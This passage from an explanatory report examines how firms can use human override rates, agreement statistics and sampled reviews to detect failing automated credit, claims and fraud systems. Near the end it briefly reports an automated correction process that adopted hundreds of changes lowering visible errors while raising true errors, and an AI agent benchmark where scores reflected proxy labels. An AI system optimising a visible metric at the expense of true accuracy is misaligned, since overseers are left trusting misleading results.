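Splitting the data also leaves fewer cases on each chart. If the first team's 500 daily claims fall evenly into ten products, each chart gets 50. By exact calculation, at least one of the ten three-sigma charts would give a false alarm about every 23 days, compared with about every 420 days for the single chart. But splitting makes a concentrated failure easier to detect. If one product's error rate jumped from 4% to 44% and nothing else changed, the overall error rate would be 8%, and the single chart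 would take about 4 days to raise an alarm. The product's own chart would have a 98% chance of raising one on the first day.

Splitting overrides by direction can also reveal a change that the total doesn't show. A scorecard that becomes too strict wrongly rejects more applicants and wrongly approves fewer. Low-side overrides may then rise while high-side overrides fall, leaving the total almost unchanged.

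### When verdicts come in clusters

The three-sigma formula assumes that verdicts are independent of each other. But one strict examiner may override many cases in a day, or a manager's email may change how the whole team treats a certain kind of claim. The daily count then varies more than the formula allows for.

Statisticians often estimate the effect by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of cases each reviewer handles in a day and ρ is the correlation between verdicts by the same reviewer on the same day. If each reviewer handles 50 cases a day, a correlation of only 0.02 nearly doubles the variance. The first team's three-sigma chart would then raise a false alarm about every 60 days. Widening the limit to restore the original false-alarm rate would increase the average detection time from about 4 days to 8.

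Fixed differences between reviewers are less of a problem if the same people handle the same number of cases every day. The daily override rate can vary more than the formula predicts when the rota changes or when reviewers change their standards from day to day. A firm can check for this extra variation by comparing the formula's prediction with the actual variation during a stable period.

Clusters of overrides can also be useful evidence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists clusters of overrides by clinicians among the signals a hospital should monitor, and recommends that senior staff distinguish random variation from bias or drift. If ten examiners all begin to override the same type of claim, it is reasonable to suspect a fault in the system first. If only one does, the cause is more likely to be that examiner, although they may be the first to notice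 a real problem.

Small samples make these comparisons difficult. An examiner on the first team who reviews 1,000 claims over 20 days would override about 53 on average, but chance alone would commonly produce anything from 39 to 67, or 3.9% to 6.7%. Much of the variation in a monthly table of individual override rates may therefore be due to chance.

### Why a falling rate also needs an alarm

A better system needs less correction, so the override rate falls as the system improves, but not to zero. Even if the system made no errors, the first team would still overrule 3% of its results by mistake. If the rate stays clearly below 3% and the firm's estimate of f is right, the reviewers must have changed.

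The most dangerous case is a system that deteriorates just as its reviewers become less attentive. Suppose the system's errors double and the first team's catch and false override rates fall to those of the weaker team. The override rate drops from 5.28% to 2.12%, even though far more wrong results get through. A chart with only an upper limit would almost never raise an alarm. A three-sigma lower limit, at 2.28%, would raise one within about two days on average.

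The formula puts the weaker team's lower limit below zero, so the team's override rate can never fall below it. The firm can still treat a day with no overrides as an alarm, since such a day would occur by chance only about once every 2,600 days. It could also use a second CUSUM that adds up shortfalls instead of excesses.

Even a real fall in the override rate can have more than one cause. When the rate declines as reviewers become familiar with a system, Kovrr's *human in the loop how to tell review is real*, from a vendor of risk-management software, describes the decline as automation bias. That may be true, but reviewers may also have learned to make fewer false overrides. If the first team halved its false overrides from 3% to 1.5%, its override rate would fall to 3.84%. The rate would also fall to 3.84% if the team's catch rate dropped from 60% to 24% instead. The first change is an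 improvement and the second is a serious failure of oversight, so a fall should lead to a check on the reviewers before anyone treats it as good news.

### Cohen's kappa

Some firms report agreement instead of overrides. The agreement rate is 100% minus the override rate, so it has the same weaknesses, and it can look especially reassuring when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose an insurer's software recommends paying 950 of every 1,000 claims and denying 50. An examiner who pays every claim without opening the file will agree with the software 95% of the time.

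Cohen's kappa is a common way to correct for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each side gives each verdict. The software recommends paying 950 of 1,000 claims and the examiner pays all of them, so they agree 95% of the time. Chance agreement is also 95%, so kappa is zero. A second examiner might uphold 25 of the 50 recommended denials and deny 25 of the 950 claims that the software would pay. That examiner also agrees with the software 95% of the time, but chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is about 0.47.

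A constructed example from Abou Mrad and colleagues shows that an AI model can agree with clinicians on most cases and still miss every unsafe one. The model and a group of clinicians each label 100 medical notes as safe or unsafe. In both versions of the example, they agree on 90 notes, and the model misses five unsafe notes and raises five false alarms. When 50 notes are unsafe, the model catches 90% of them and kappa is 0.80, but when only five are unsafe, it catches none and kappa is slightly below zero.

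However, kappa has two drawbacks as a way to detect a failing system. It measures agreement, not accuracy, so examiners who copy every recommendation get a perfect score of 1. It also depends on how common each verdict is. Someone who labels 90% of safe notes and 90% of unsafe notes correctly has a kappa of 0.80 when half the notes are unsafe, but only about 0.43 when 5% are. A different mix of cases could therefore change kappa even if the system and the reviewers stayed the same.

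Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend publishing the full table of counts for each yes-or-no criterion, along with the share of failures caught and an agreement coefficient. To do this for its reviewers, a firm would need to know the right answers for at least a sample of cases, which ordinary verdicts do not provide.

### Fixed thresholds

Despite these complications, many guides give a single number or range for a healthy override rate. Compliance Action suggested an audit at 5% in a 1999 column, and also reported a rumour that some bank examiners used an unwritten guideline of 10%. A post in the bankers' forum thread *pricing and uw exception management for fl purpose* describes a bank that allowed up to 15% low-side and 10% high-side overrides during a six-month trial of automated underwriting. The bank cut these limits to 10% and 5% after comparing the resulting loans with its expectations.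 Some compliance guidance treats rates below about 2% to 5% as a sign of automation bias, and rates above 20% to 30% as a sign of a poor system.

The formula gives the error rate that a system would need in order to reach each threshold, if the catch and false override rates stayed fixed:

| Override rate | Error rate needed, first team | Error rate needed, weaker team |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5% | 29% |
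| 10% | 12% | 64% |
| 20% | 30% | Impossible |
| 30% | 47% | Impossible |

A 5% trigger would start an audit of the first team while the system was working normally, but it would not start one of the weaker team until the system got 29% of reviewed cases wrong. The weaker team could never reach a 20% ceiling, because it overrides only 15% of cases even when the system is always wrong.

An override rate inside the supposedly healthy range of 5% to 20% is no more reassuring. The first team's rate is in that range before and after the system's errors double. The reviewer who overrides one case in ten at random also stays inside it.

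Very low override rates deserve more suspicion, but they are also ambiguous. Kovrr says a rate near zero means either a perfect model or an absent reviewer, and considers the second more common, but gives no data. *human in the loop the false assurance*, from the executive newsletter AI Boardroom Brief, suggests that approval rates near 99% probably indicate a "rubber stamp".

A low override rate can come from careful reviewers checking an accurate system, or from reviewers who miss most of the errors of a less accurate one. Suppose one system is wrong in 0.5% of cases, and its reviewers catch 90% of the errors and overrule 0.5% of correct decisions. Suppose another is wrong in 5% of cases, and its reviewers catch 15% of the errors and overrule 0.3% of correct decisions. Both teams will overrule about 1% of all decisions. At 500 cases a day, the first team will miss about one error every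 four days, while the second will miss about 21 every day.

Tasche offers a more principled limit, based on how well the model separates good borrowers from bad. For rating models that sort borrowers into grades, Tasche combines the grades into two groups, "safe" and "risky", and calculates how often this simplified system would misclassify a borrower. That error rate is the upper bound on overrides. The bound assumes that staff override only fundamental errors, where a safe borrower has a risky grade or the reverse.

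If the scores of defaulters and survivors follow bell curves with the same spread, the bound depends only on the accuracy ratio, a standard measure that is 0 for a model with no predictive power and 1 for a perfect one. The bound is about 12% for an accuracy ratio of 0.9, 18% for 0.8 and 32% for 0.5. A single ceiling of 20% would therefore be too loose for a very good model and too tight for a mediocre one.

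Tasche argues that a rate above the bound always indicates a problem, because either the staff are overriding too much or the model is weaker than the bank believed. A rate below it is harder to interpret, because the model may be better than expected or the staff may be missing its errors.

The bound is also very high. With an accuracy ratio of 0.8 and a default rate of 1%, the simplified system misclassifies about 182 of every 1,000 borrowers, and about 180 of those would have repaid. As Tasche acknowledges, staff could not identify most of them with reasonable certainty. The bound may help a bank that wants to restrain excessive overrides, but it would be a poor way to detect a failing system. For a model this accurate, the override rate could rise from 5.28% to 7.56% and still be less than half the bound.

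## Which cases reach a reviewer

The override-rate formula covers only reviewed cases, and firms rarely choose those cases at random. In card fraud, for example, analysts usually see only the payments that raised an alert.

Suppose a card issuer's model raises 1,000 alerts a day and analysts confirm 200 of them as fraud. Another 50 frauds a day score below the alert threshold, so the model flags 80% of all fraud. The confirmation rate, which is this queue's agreement rate, is 20%. A new attack then adds 300 frauds a day, all scoring below the threshold. Analysts still receive 1,000 alerts and confirm 200, so the confirmation rate stays at 20%, but the model now flags only 200 of 550 frauds, or 36%. Better analysts or a more sensitive control chart wouldn't help, because the new frauds never reach an analyst.

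Models miss a lot of fraud even in normal conditions. In *FiFAR*, Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) trained a model to detect fraudulent bank account applications. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of genuine applications, it caught 57.9% of the fraudulent ones. If reviewers saw only the flagged applications, they would give no verdict on the other 42.1% of the fraud.

### What fills the queue

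*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues) describes the process at a payments company and analyses more than 75 million online card transactions, about 0.2% of which were fraudulent. A model ranks authorised payments by risk, and investigators check the cards used for the riskiest ones. The researchers assumed, in agreement with the company, that investigators could check 100 cards a day.

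With a fixed number of checks, the confirmation rate depends heavily on how much fraud there is. On a day with 50 fraudulent cards, a model that places 40 of them among the 100 checked has a confirmation rate of 40%. On a day with 20, it might find 16, for a rate of 16%, even though it has found 80% of the fraudulent cards on both days. In the real data, the rate peaked in February 2015, the month with the most fraudulent cards, and was low in October 2014, the month with the fewest. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues correct for this by dividing the rate by the highest rate possible that day. But this requires the total number of fraudulent cards, which the issuer learns only after customers have had time to report them.

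Other firms send reviewers the cases where the model's confidence is lowest. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of fraud analysts at an online merchant who review perhaps 5% of purchases. A lender's referral band works in much the same way. In both set-ups, if the model starts making wrong decisions with high confidence, fewer of its mistakes reach reviewers.

The broken data feed described earlier would have this effect. An applicant who should have scored 200 might score 230 and get a loan without review. Another who should have scored 170 might fall in the referral band instead. The underwriters would then see weaker applicants than before, and their override rate could move in either direction. A sudden change in the number of referrals may be a clearer warning than the verdicts.

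### When routing changes the override rate

A firm can also change its override rate just by changing which cases it sends for review. Suppose a lender's underwriters review 1,000 applications a month from a narrow band of scores and override the system on 150 of them, or 15%. The lender then widens the band, which adds 2,000 easier applications a month, and the underwriters override 60 of those, or 3%. The overall override rate is now 210 in 3,000, or 7%, although neither the model nor the underwriters have changed.

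The simplest correction is stratification, or calculating a separate rate for each group of similar cases. The rate in the original band was 15% both before and after the change. A lender that wants a single figure can combine the rates using fixed weights, such as one third for the original band and two thirds for the added one. The combined rate then changes only if the rate in at least one band changes.

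Fixed weights can also reveal a problem that the ordinary rate hides. Suppose that in a later month more of the reviewed applications come from the easier band:

| Month | Original band | Added band | All reviewed cases | Rate with fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After widening | 150 of 1,000 (15%) | 60 of 2,000 (3%) | 210 of 3,000 (7%) | 7% |
| Later month | 105 of 500 (21%) | 105 of 2,500 (4.2%) | 210 of 3,000 (7%) | 9.8% |

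The override rate has risen by two fifths in both bands, but the overall rate is still 7% because the mix of cases has changed. The fixed-weight rate, which holds the mix constant, has risen to 9.8%.

Score bands are a poor basis for stratification if the scores change meaning. After a lender recalibrates its scorecard, an applicant who would have scored 204 might score 220, so the same band contains different people. The lender can keep running the old scorecard in the background and use it to define the groups, or it can group cases by something the model doesn't determine, such as the product or loan amount. Neither method would reveal the 300 frauds in the earlier example, because weighting helps only with groups that have some verdicts.

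### Outcomes that nobody observes

Later outcomes may not fill these gaps, because a firm's own decisions determine which outcomes it sees. *The Selective Labels Problem* illustrates this selective-labels problem with bail, where a court can learn whether a defendant returns for a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant. Similarly, a lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

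| Decision | Verdict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Payment approved without an alert | None | A dispute, if the customer notices the fraud |
| Payment blocked automatically | Usually none, unless the customer complains | None |
| Loan approved without review | None | Repayment or default |
| Loan refused without review | None | None |
| Loan referred, then approved | Yes | Repayment or default |
| Loan referred, then refused | Yes | None |

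*SR-Fraud* (2026) proposes an AI agent that revises fraud rules. The agent learns from payments that went through, because blocked payments have no outcome. Missing outcomes also affect the review of overrides in credit. A lender can check whether applicants approved through low-side overrides repaid, but it can't check whether those declined through high-side overrides would have, because they never received a loan.

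*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines 9,780 loan applications to a German bank. The bank accepted 4,000, and 169 of those borrowers defaulted, a rate of 4.2%. The rate for all applicants would be 1.7% if none of the 5,780 refused applicants would have defaulted, and 60.8% if all of them would have. Both extremes are implausible, but the repayment records can't rule out either without an assumption about the refused applicants.

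Lenders often make such assumptions through reject inference, which estimates how refused applicants would have behaved. In a simple version, the lender fits a model to accepted applicants, uses it to predict which refused applicants would have defaulted, and refits the model to both groups. *Reject Inference* (2025) reports that specialists still disagree about the method, with some attributing any benefit to chance and others reporting moderate gains. In simulations where acceptance depended only on recorded information, the method in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) recovered part of the performance lost by training only on accepted applicants.

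Human overrides often break that condition. The lender in the earlier example approved 460 of the 4,000 applicants who scored below 210. If underwriters chose people with large deposits, and the scorecard has no field for deposits, those 460 will probably repay more often than the 3,540 refused applicants would have. A method that assumes equal risk at equal scores would then underestimate the refused applicants' risk, and the error would be larger the better the underwriters were at choosing who would repay.

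Reweighting the accepted applicants to resemble the refused ones doesn't always work either. If a lender has refused every applicant of a certain kind, it has no similar borrowers to give extra weight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the data include everything the decision-maker knew. They propose using consistent expert decisions to fill some of the gaps. This seems reasonable when the experts are right, but it would also preserve any mistake they all share.

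Payment firms have the same difficulty with blocked transactions. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used newer fraud scores to estimate the risk of payments that an older system had blocked. Adding those payments to the training data raised precision (weighted by transaction value) by an average of 3.36 percentage points compared with training on approved payments alone. But the method can pass on the old system's bias if that system blocked payments because of features the newer models don't observe.

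Accuracy figures may not reveal the problem. In *The Illusion of Improvement*, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) tested several reject-inference methods on three real datasets, retraining the models repeatedly. Accuracy improved, but recall, the share of people who would default that the models identified, collapsed. Like the agreement rate, accuracy can look reassuring when one outcome is much more common than the other.

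### When verdicts become training data

Fraud teams also use analysts' verdicts to retrain the model. This gives it fresh examples but can also teach it the analysts' mistakes.

Suppose 1,000 alerts contain 200 frauds, and analysts wrongly clear 40 of them, all of one kind. They confirm the other 160, so they agree with 16% of the alerts. After retraining on these verdicts, the model gives low scores to that kind of fraud and also to 200 payments that really were false alarms. It now raises 760 alerts, and analysts confirm the same 160, so agreement rises to 21%. Part of this rise is a real improvement, because analysts deal with 200 fewer false alarms. But the 40 frauds no longer raise alerts, so analysts can't correct their earlier mistake by reviewing alerts more carefully.

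Customers may eventually dispute those 40 payments, which gives the issuer a chance to correct the labels. Wrongly refused loans and wrongly denied claims often get no such correction. If an insurer trains a model on examiners' past denials, any mistaken denial that nobody contested becomes an example of a correct one.

In *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) separated investigators' feedback, which arrives quickly but covers only the riskiest payments, from the labels that become available for all payments several days later. They trained one model on each and averaged the two estimated probabilities of fraud, which produced more precise alerts than pooling the data.

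The later, larger study of more than 75 million transactions reached the same conclusion. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also simulated sudden changes in fraud by joining data from months that were far apart. The combined model's precision fell by 7.7% after the change, compared with 12.5% for a model that used only delayed labels, so recent verdicts helped the system adapt. However, a model trained only on verdicts was good at identifying the riskiest cards but by far the worst of those tested at ranking all transactions, a weakness that a firm would miss if it judged the model only by its alerts.

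In one study, researchers tried to correct the verdict data by giving less weight to payments that were more likely to be reviewed. This made the model perform worse, probably because those payments were also the most likely to be fraudulent, and the model most needed to learn from them. The same correction worked when the training cases were drawn at random from payments above €500.

*The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that a real system blocked 1% of defrauded cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day and a large majority within a week to ten days. At least for a large attack, these figures are much more encouraging than the 120 days that customers may have to dispute a payment. If the new attack followed the same pattern and each fraud involved a different card, the issuer would block about 90 of the first day's 300 cards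 within a day. Blocking the cards would probably take longer if the attack raised no alerts, since customers would have to discover all of the fraud themselves.

Real data seldom include several analysts' verdicts on the same case, so Alves and colleagues simulated a team of 50. Each simulated analyst gives a verdict on every application, and the chance of a mistake depends on the application's details and, for most of the team, on the model's score. One group follows the score especially closely. They used the data to test ways of assigning cases to people, not to detect failures, but someone could also use them to simulate an incident and compare the verdicts a firm would see with those it would miss. The results would depend on how closely the simulated mistakes resemble real ones.

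AI agents that build or adjust these systems can learn from the same flawed labels. *Argo-Bench* (2026) asked agents to find couriers who were stealing orders in a simulated business. In one run, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, labelled couriers as thieves if the risk engine had deactivated them or staff had confirmed a theft. The agent's best model scored 0.932 out of 1 at ranking couriers by these labels. This score measures how well the model predicted earlier decisions, so it doesn't establish how well it identified actual thieves. The prompt had recommended these labels, and the agent noted that they were only proxies for intent.

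*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) simulates compliance checks at a lender where reviewers examined every case the system flagged but only 5% of those it cleared. A rule change made the system flag too many cases, and an automated process searched for corrections. When the process accepted any change that reduced the errors visible in recent cases, it adopted 309 changes that increased the true error rate. False alarms fell mainly because the system had become too lenient, and in 49 of 90 runs the final system missed more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged.

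The process had given equal weight to every error reviewers saw, although they saw every false alarm but only about one in 20 missed cases. Counting each discovered miss 20 times would have made the two comparable. In a separate test, Akhtyamov required each change to improve results on past cases relabelled under the new rule, without making more than a few correct decisions wrong. The process then accepted 144 changes, none of which increased errors on another set of past cases.

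### Sampling cases that would skip review

A firm can get verdicts on straight-through decisions by sending a sample of them to reviewers. The sample has to be random, or at least drawn with known probabilities. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that the estimated error rate is only out of date unless the choice of labelled cases or the labelling delay depends on the model or the true answer, in which case the estimate can be biased.

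Random review needs only a fairly small sample when errors are common. If an insurer's system is wrong on 4% of the claims it pays automatically, a daily sample of 100 will contain about four errors. If the error rate doubles, the sample will contain about eight, though the examiners still have to recognise them.

Fraud is much rarer, so the same approach takes far more work. Suppose the card issuer in the first example processes 500,000 payments a day and 499,000 raise no alert. Reviewing a random sample of 1,000 of those would double the analysts' workload. The sample would contain an average of 0.1 frauds a day before the attack and 0.7 during it. On about half of the days during the attack, the analysts would find no fraud in the sample, even if they phoned every cardholder and recognised every fraud.

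Sampling just below the alert threshold can be much more productive. Suppose 20,000 payments a day fall in that range, including 30 frauds before the attack and 200 once it begins. A daily random sample of 500 would contain an average of 0.75 frauds before the attack and five during it. An alarm triggered by five or more frauds in a day's sample would go off falsely about once every 1,000 days and would detect the attack in about two days on average. Reviewing the sample would increase the workload by half. But it would catch few of the new frauds if they had very low scores, as they might in a well-disguised attack.

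The issuer could therefore take another 500 from the remaining 479,000 payments. To estimate total fraud, it would multiply the frauds found near the threshold by 40, because it sampled one in 40 of those payments, and the frauds found in the larger group by 958, because it sampled one in 958. The estimate would be unbiased, but a single fraud found in the larger group would raise it by almost 1,000. If that group contained 150 frauds, the sample would include none of them on about six days in seven. *Hidden Tails* (2026) suggests directing effort to the cases where revealing the outcome would remove the most uncertainty for its cost.

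Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, calculated how random audits affect the total amount of human work. Deng allowed the system to act alone only in score ranges where audits had shown an acceptable error rate, and sent everything else to people. The tests used public datasets and simulated the audits by revealing known labels after a delay. On online payments with a fraud rate of 3.7%, the results were:

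| Share of payments selected for audit | Share of payments that people had to review |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

Raising the audit rate from 5% to 10% reduced total work, because the extra evidence let the system handle more payments alone. Above 10%, further audits added more work than they saved.

The calculation was less favourable for card payments with a fraud rate of about 0.15%. With audits of 20% of payments, people still had to review 46% on average. One reason is that it takes many cases to show that an error rate is low. By the formula Deng uses, a single test needs 149 audits without an error to establish with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 2%, and 2,995 to establish that it is below 0.1%. Even then, the audits cover only past payments, so the firm has to make an assumption about how quickly the error rate can change.

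Lenders can test refusals by approving a small random share of the applicants they would normally reject. Scarone and Baeza-Yates found that approving 2% to 5% was enough to diagnose how severe the feedback loop was, at almost no cost in their experiments. For the lender that refused 3,540 applicants, this would mean 71 to 177 extra loans. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) limits its simulated random approvals to borderline applicants. This should keep losses down, but it would miss good applicants whom a faulty rule had pushed far below the cut-off.

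The lender would also have to wait months to see who defaulted. For an earlier warning, it could ask underwriters to review a random sample of refused applications, which might take only a few days. Their verdicts would be opinions rather than outcomes, but they would cover refusals that nobody had previously checked.

Reviewers may resist checking cases other than the riskiest ones. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues dismissed the idea of asking fraud investigators to check informative but possibly genuine payments. They expected investigators to ignore the requests, and warned that each extra check would leave a riskier payment unchecked. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) nevertheless studied how to choose payments for investigators partly by what the model could learn from them. A firm that adopts random sampling will probably need to set aside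 time for it, because analysts judged by the fraud they catch have little reason to spend a day phoning customers about ordinary purchases.

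## Why reviewers overrule a system that is working

The override rate can rise even when the system is working as well as before. A lender may have told its underwriters to make exceptions for a new group of customers, or a sales target may have given them a reason to approve weaker applicants. A firm that uses overrides as a warning has to separate these overrides from those caused by a real fault.

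### Policy, informational and intuitive overrides

The OCC's 1997 division of overrides by reason is a useful starting point, because each kind reveals something different about the model.

A policy override applies a standing exception. Suppose a lender starts approving existing mortgage customers who score up to 20 points below the cut-off. Its low-side override rate will jump when the rule takes effect, but the lender can't tell from the jump whether the scorecard works. The lender should count these overrides separately, or build the exception into the software so that these approvals no longer count as overrides.

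An informational override depends on facts the model lacks. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow et al., 2025) draws on interviews with 19 experts on consumer lending in Germany, ten of whom worked for lenders. One adviser described a customer who had accepted severance pay ten months before his pension began. The payment easily covered those months, but the rating system treated him as having no income. A steady rate of such overrides suggests a lasting gap in the model, like the missing field for deposits in the earlier example. A sudden increase is more worrying, because the model may have lost data it used to receive. For example, if a data feed breaks and incomes arrive blank, an underwriter can still see the applicant's income on a payslip.

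Intuitive overrides are the hardest to interpret. The same adviser often heard credit staff object to a sound business because an earlier customer in its sector had defaulted. Another interviewee said some lenders refuse a loan that looks good on paper if the employee has a bad feeling about it. That feeling could reflect years of experience or simple prejudice, and the two can't be told apart from the override record alone. If intuitive overrides rise suddenly, it makes sense to look at the reviewers first.

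### Sales targets and approval rules

Pay can affect how often staff disagree with a model, even where the firm doesn't allow overrides. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied 242,011 consumer loan applications at a large European bank. The bank's software rated each applicant from 1 (best) to 24 (worst) and rejected anyone rated worse than the cut-off. Loan officers couldn't override a rejection, but they could change the data they had entered and ask for a new rating. Their bonuses, worth up to 25% of salary, depended on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether borrowers repaid.

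In one case, an officer entered a €4,000 loan application from a customer with debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900. The rating was 12, one notch too weak to pass. The officer raised the income figure to €1,950 and cut the debt figure to €10,000, which improved the rating to 11. The officer then tried a debt figure of €19,000, but the application failed again, so the officer went back to €10,000 and made the loan.

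Officers made an average of 1.83 rating attempts per application, and repeat attempts jumped where the first rating fell just short of the cut-off. Some of the changes were probably honest corrections, but a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of attempts was associated with a 10% to 15% higher default rate. Defaults were also more common when officers made the changes quickly. The bank's official systems kept only the last attempt, so its override rate was zero even though officers were effectively overruling the model. Berg and colleagues could see the earlier attempts only because one risk-management system had archived them.

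In January 2009 the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 but left the officers' sales targets unchanged. The jump in repeat attempts moved to the new cut-off. Anyone monitoring those attempts would have seen officers suddenly disagree about different applicants, even though the rating model had not changed.

Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) studied a controlled experiment in which a lender switched loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on volume. The officers' origination rate rose by 31%, the size of their loans by 15% and the default rate by 28%. The officers gained more influence over approvals, but their recommendations were no more informative. Loans made at the end of the month were more likely to be poor. A lender with monthly sales targets might therefore see low-side overrides peak every month-end even when nothing is wrong with its scorecard.

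Requiring a second person to approve a decision can also change what the first person does. *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2015) analysed 10,568 credit ratings of small businesses at six Swiss banks. A model calculated each rating from the firm's accounts, its repayment history and the loan officer's answers to seven questions about its management and prospects. The loan officer could then override the rating. More than three-quarters of the ratings also needed approval from a credit officer, who had no sales target.

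Loan officers used their discretion about equally often whether or not a rating needed approval, but they proposed higher ratings when approval was needed, and credit officers partly reversed the increase. More experienced loan officers inflated the parts of the rating that credit officers were least likely to correct. If a bank began to require approval for more loans, it could therefore see more upward changes by loan officers and more downward corrections by credit officers, even if the model had not changed. Counting how often staff altered ratings, without recording the direction of each change, might miss both effects.

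Brown and colleagues found that the approval step didn't make the ratings more informative. A second reviewer seems to have been much more useful in mortgage lending. *Playing the Devil's Advocate* (Berg, 2015) examined 75,000 applications at a bank that required a risk manager's approval for loans it considered risky, and found that the requirement cut default rates by more than half. One likely reason is that small-business lending leaves more to the loan officer's judgement, so a second person has less to check that judgement against.

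Changing the incentives directly may work better. Cole et al. (2011) paid loan officers under different schemes to assess real applications, and collected 14,675 lending decisions. Some schemes rewarded every loan made, while others rewarded loans that performed well or penalised defaults. Brown and colleagues, who cite a later version of the experiment, report that rewarding loan quality made officers screen applicants more carefully and reduced credit risk.

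### Giving lenders discretion over a machine's recommendation

The best direct test of discretion comes from trade credit, in which suppliers let business customers pay later. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports an experiment with 428 suppliers that used a credit-scoring platform. The platform scored each customer and recommended a credit limit. The researchers randomly gave about half of the suppliers an on-screen slider to raise or lower the recommended limit, and told them to use it to apply their expertise and private information.

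Suppliers often disagreed with the system even though nobody had reported a fault. The amount they lent differed from the recommended limit by 62% on average. After the slider appeared on the screen, the gap grew by 18% more among suppliers that had it than among those that didn't. The slider had increased disagreement while the scoring model stayed the same.

The extra discretion helped overall. In the two months after the slider was introduced, late payments fell by 13% more among suppliers who had it than among those who didn't. Nearly all of the benefit came from private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model probably had the least information. For public companies, and private ones that used social media, suppliers with the slider did no better than the others.

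They did worse with customers that several suppliers were competing for. But their total orders also grew by much more, so some of them may have knowingly accepted a higher risk of late payment to win sales. The default figures can make such an override look like a mistake even when it makes commercial sense. The override also isn't evidence against the credit model, which wasn't designed to predict sales.

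Costello and colleagues also checked whether suppliers were all correcting the same error in the score. If they were, they should have adjusted the same customer's limit by similar amounts. But the standard deviation of their adjustments for the same customer in the same month was more than three times the average adjustment, which suggests they were acting on private knowledge or their own preferences. A bank could run a similar check by giving the same files to several underwriters. If they independently change the result in the same direction and by a similar amount, the fault is more likely to be in the model.

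A Chinese study also found that people add most when they have information the model lacks. According to the slides for *The value of Man in AI and Man*, a small-business lender in Zhejiang used only human judgement until 2020, then only AI, and from mid-2023 had loan officers decide after seeing the AI's recommendation. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they used more soft information, meaning facts that are hard to reduce to a number. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's.

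Training may also raise override rates. In *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026), Tian Lu of Arizona State University discusses a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question an AI's recommendations. A lender that adopted this approach would probably record more overrides, and the increase would reflect better review.

### Do overrides beat the model?

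The lending evidence is mixed. Costello and colleagues cite one earlier study in which loan officers' discretion helped to predict defaults, and another in which loans approved through discretion performed no differently from the rest. In *Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment in car lending, an algorithm earned 10.2% higher profits than human underwriters, with 6.8% lower default rates. The experiment compared people with an algorithm, so it didn't test overrides directly. The underwriters matched the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but did worse on riskier, more complex ones, which is discouraging for lenders that send their most doubtful applications to people.

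The largest study of overrides comes from outside finance. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) followed 259,571 people supervised by US federal probation officers. A scoring tool used 15 factors, such as criminal history and employment, to place each person in one of four risk levels. Officers could change the level with a supervisor's approval. They did so in 10.6% of cases, nearly always to raise it.

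The table shows the share of these 27,480 people whom police arrested again within two years, grouped first by the tool's original level and then by the level after the override.

| Risk level | Rearrested, by original level | Rearrested, by level after override |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| Low/moderate | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Moderate | 27.9% | 16.9% |
| High | 18.2% (only 33 people) | 16.9% |

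The original risk levels separated people fairly well by rearrest rate, except for the tiny high-risk group. After the overrides, people at the moderate and high levels had the same rearrest rate. The overrides also reduced the AUC from 0.67 to 0.56. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person who was rearrested had a higher risk level than one who wasn't, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

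Much of the damage came from a policy override that let officers move people convicted of sex offences to the highest level whatever their score. The policy existed partly because of doubts about whether the tool worked for this group, but later research found that it did. Among discretionary overrides, which officers made on their own judgement, the AUC fell only from 0.67 to 0.63.

The study may make the overrides look worse than they were, because officers supervise people at higher levels more closely, which could have prevented some arrests. Cohen and colleagues reply that the overall rearrest rate was 15% under both sets of levels, but the two rates had to match because both sets contain the same people. This is less of a problem in lending, where an underwriter's override usually does little to change whether the borrower can repay.

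More than half the reasons officers gave for discretionary overrides were factors the tool had already counted, such as drug problems or criminal history. Judging by the rearrest figures, officers seem mostly to have counted these factors twice, though they may have believed the tool gave them too little weight. Underwriters could easily double-count missed payments in the same way. A lender that took all such overrides as evidence of a faulty scorecard might replace one that was more accurate than its staff.

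### Algorithm aversion

People may also overrule a sound system because they have recently seen it fail. They tend to lose more confidence in an algorithm after it makes a mistake than in a person who makes the same mistake, a tendency that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In their experiments, people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. The experiments did not involve credit or claims decisions.

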